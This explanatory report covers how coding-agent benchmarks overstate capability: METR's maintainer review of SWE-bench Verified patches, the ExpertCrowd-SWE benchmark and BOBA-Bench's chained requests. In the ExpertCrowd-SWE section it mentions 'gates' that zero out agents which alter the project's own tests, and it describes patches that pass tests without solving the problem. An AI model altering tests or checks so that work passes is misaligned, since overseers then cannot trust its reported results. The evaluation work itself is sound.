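In a study reported in March 2026, METR had four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in Verified, review agents' patches as they would any contribution. The 296 patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 265 of them had passed the hidden tests.

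The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' original patches without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted 68% of them, although all 47 had originally been merged. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 points below the test score (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. METR also found signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but this result was weaker and largely disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best when released.

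Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, which makes them false passes. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the faults shifted from failed tests towards poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

METR does not treat the gap as proof that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't revise its work after a review, as human developers usually do. The developers' patches were finished versions, so the comparison favoured people. Better prompts might also have solved many of the style problems. The agents had an advantage too, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which a real reviewer might have demanded.

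The adjustment could make the agents look worse by comparison if the maintainers recognised some of the old patches and so accepted them more readily. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, and they judged old issues by current standards.

Both measurements use the same tasks and patches, so the whole gap comes from the change of grader. The study shows that, at least for models up to late 2025, a SWE-bench score of 60% should not be read as the share of issues an agent could close without further work from people. It doesn't show that agents fail on different problems.

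### Tasks written by engineers

Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote the tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. Each wrote a request for a project they knew well, along with an unpublished solution. The 100 tasks cover 87 projects and 11 languages. The median request is 148 words long, but the median solution changes 471 lines.

A grader gives partial credit based on a list of weighted criteria. It checks most of them by using the program from outside, so solutions with different internal designs can earn full marks. For 35 tasks, the builders confirmed that an alternative correct solution passes. Some criteria are "blockers", and missing one caps the score, for example at 60%. Fourteen tasks have "gates", such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, and an agent that breaks one gets zero.

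| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |

SWE-bench gives no partial credit, so the right-hand column is closer to a resolution rate. By that measure, the best model finished about a quarter of its attempts, while models of the same generation score well above 90% on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

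Most of that difference isn't evidence of a failure to generalise, because the builders selected the final tasks for being difficult for current models, and the solutions are far longer than those in SWE-bench. Removing the blockers and gates would raise Claude Opus 5.5's average score by only 3.7 points, so they account for little of the gap.

The change in ranking is harder to dismiss. Claude Fable 5.1 was about two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on SWE-Bench Pro V2, but 17 points behind it on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came third among these models on DeepSWE, another benchmark with purpose-written tasks, but sixth here. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* cautions that the two benchmarks differ in tasks, scoring and scaffold. Still, a buyer who chose a model for its lead of a few points on one benchmark could easily have picked the weaker model on the other.

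The tasks don't test agents on wholly unfamiliar code either. The requested changes are new, but the projects are public and the models have probably trained on them.

### One request after another

In SWE-bench, the agent works on code that the project's developers wrote and tested. When someone gives an agent a series of requests, as in about half of the JetBrains sessions, the agent is often working on code it wrote itself.

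*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduces BOBA-Bench, which tests agents on successive changes to the same code. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from 140 Python projects. A language model wrote the requests from tests that developers had added over a stretch of each project's history. The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation and works on the code left after the previous request. Hidden tests run after every request, but the agent never learns the result.

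Ten models completed about 95% of the requests when they started from the developers' code, but 66 to 84% within the 20-request chains. At the end, the code passed every test in only 51% of chains on average. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate, at 66.7%.

Much of the fall from 95% to 51% is simple arithmetic. If an agent succeeds on each request with a probability of 95% and its mistakes are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is:

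0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Cuadron and Gupta found that agents got through 39% of chains without a failure or broken test, which is close to this figure. In other chains, the agents repaired their earlier mistakes before the end. The low completion rate therefore doesn't mean the individual requests had become harder.

But mistakes also made later requests harder. The table shows how often the next request succeeded, depending on how many earlier requests were still failing:

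| Model | None | One | Two | Three or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |

Some of this decline arises because difficult requests tend to come together. Cuadron and Gupta checked for this by giving agents the same requests on the developers' code, where the agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than after an unnoticed mistake. The requests and grading were identical and only the code differed, so this gap limits what a single-issue score can predict.

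The agents could not do the missing check themselves. When the researchers showed them finished work, they correctly judged whether it was right only 53% of the time. Telling them once that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the work, raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%. But it also led agents to break previously working tests in 3 to 9% more of the chains.

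BOBA-Bench covers only Python, many of its projects are small, and no person has reviewed the written requests. A request also doesn't necessarily depend on the one before it. When tests had confirmed that the agents' own code was correct, the agents did nearly as well on it as on the developers' code, with an average difference of about one point. Their success on single requests therefore carries over to a longer project if somebody checks each step before asking for the next.
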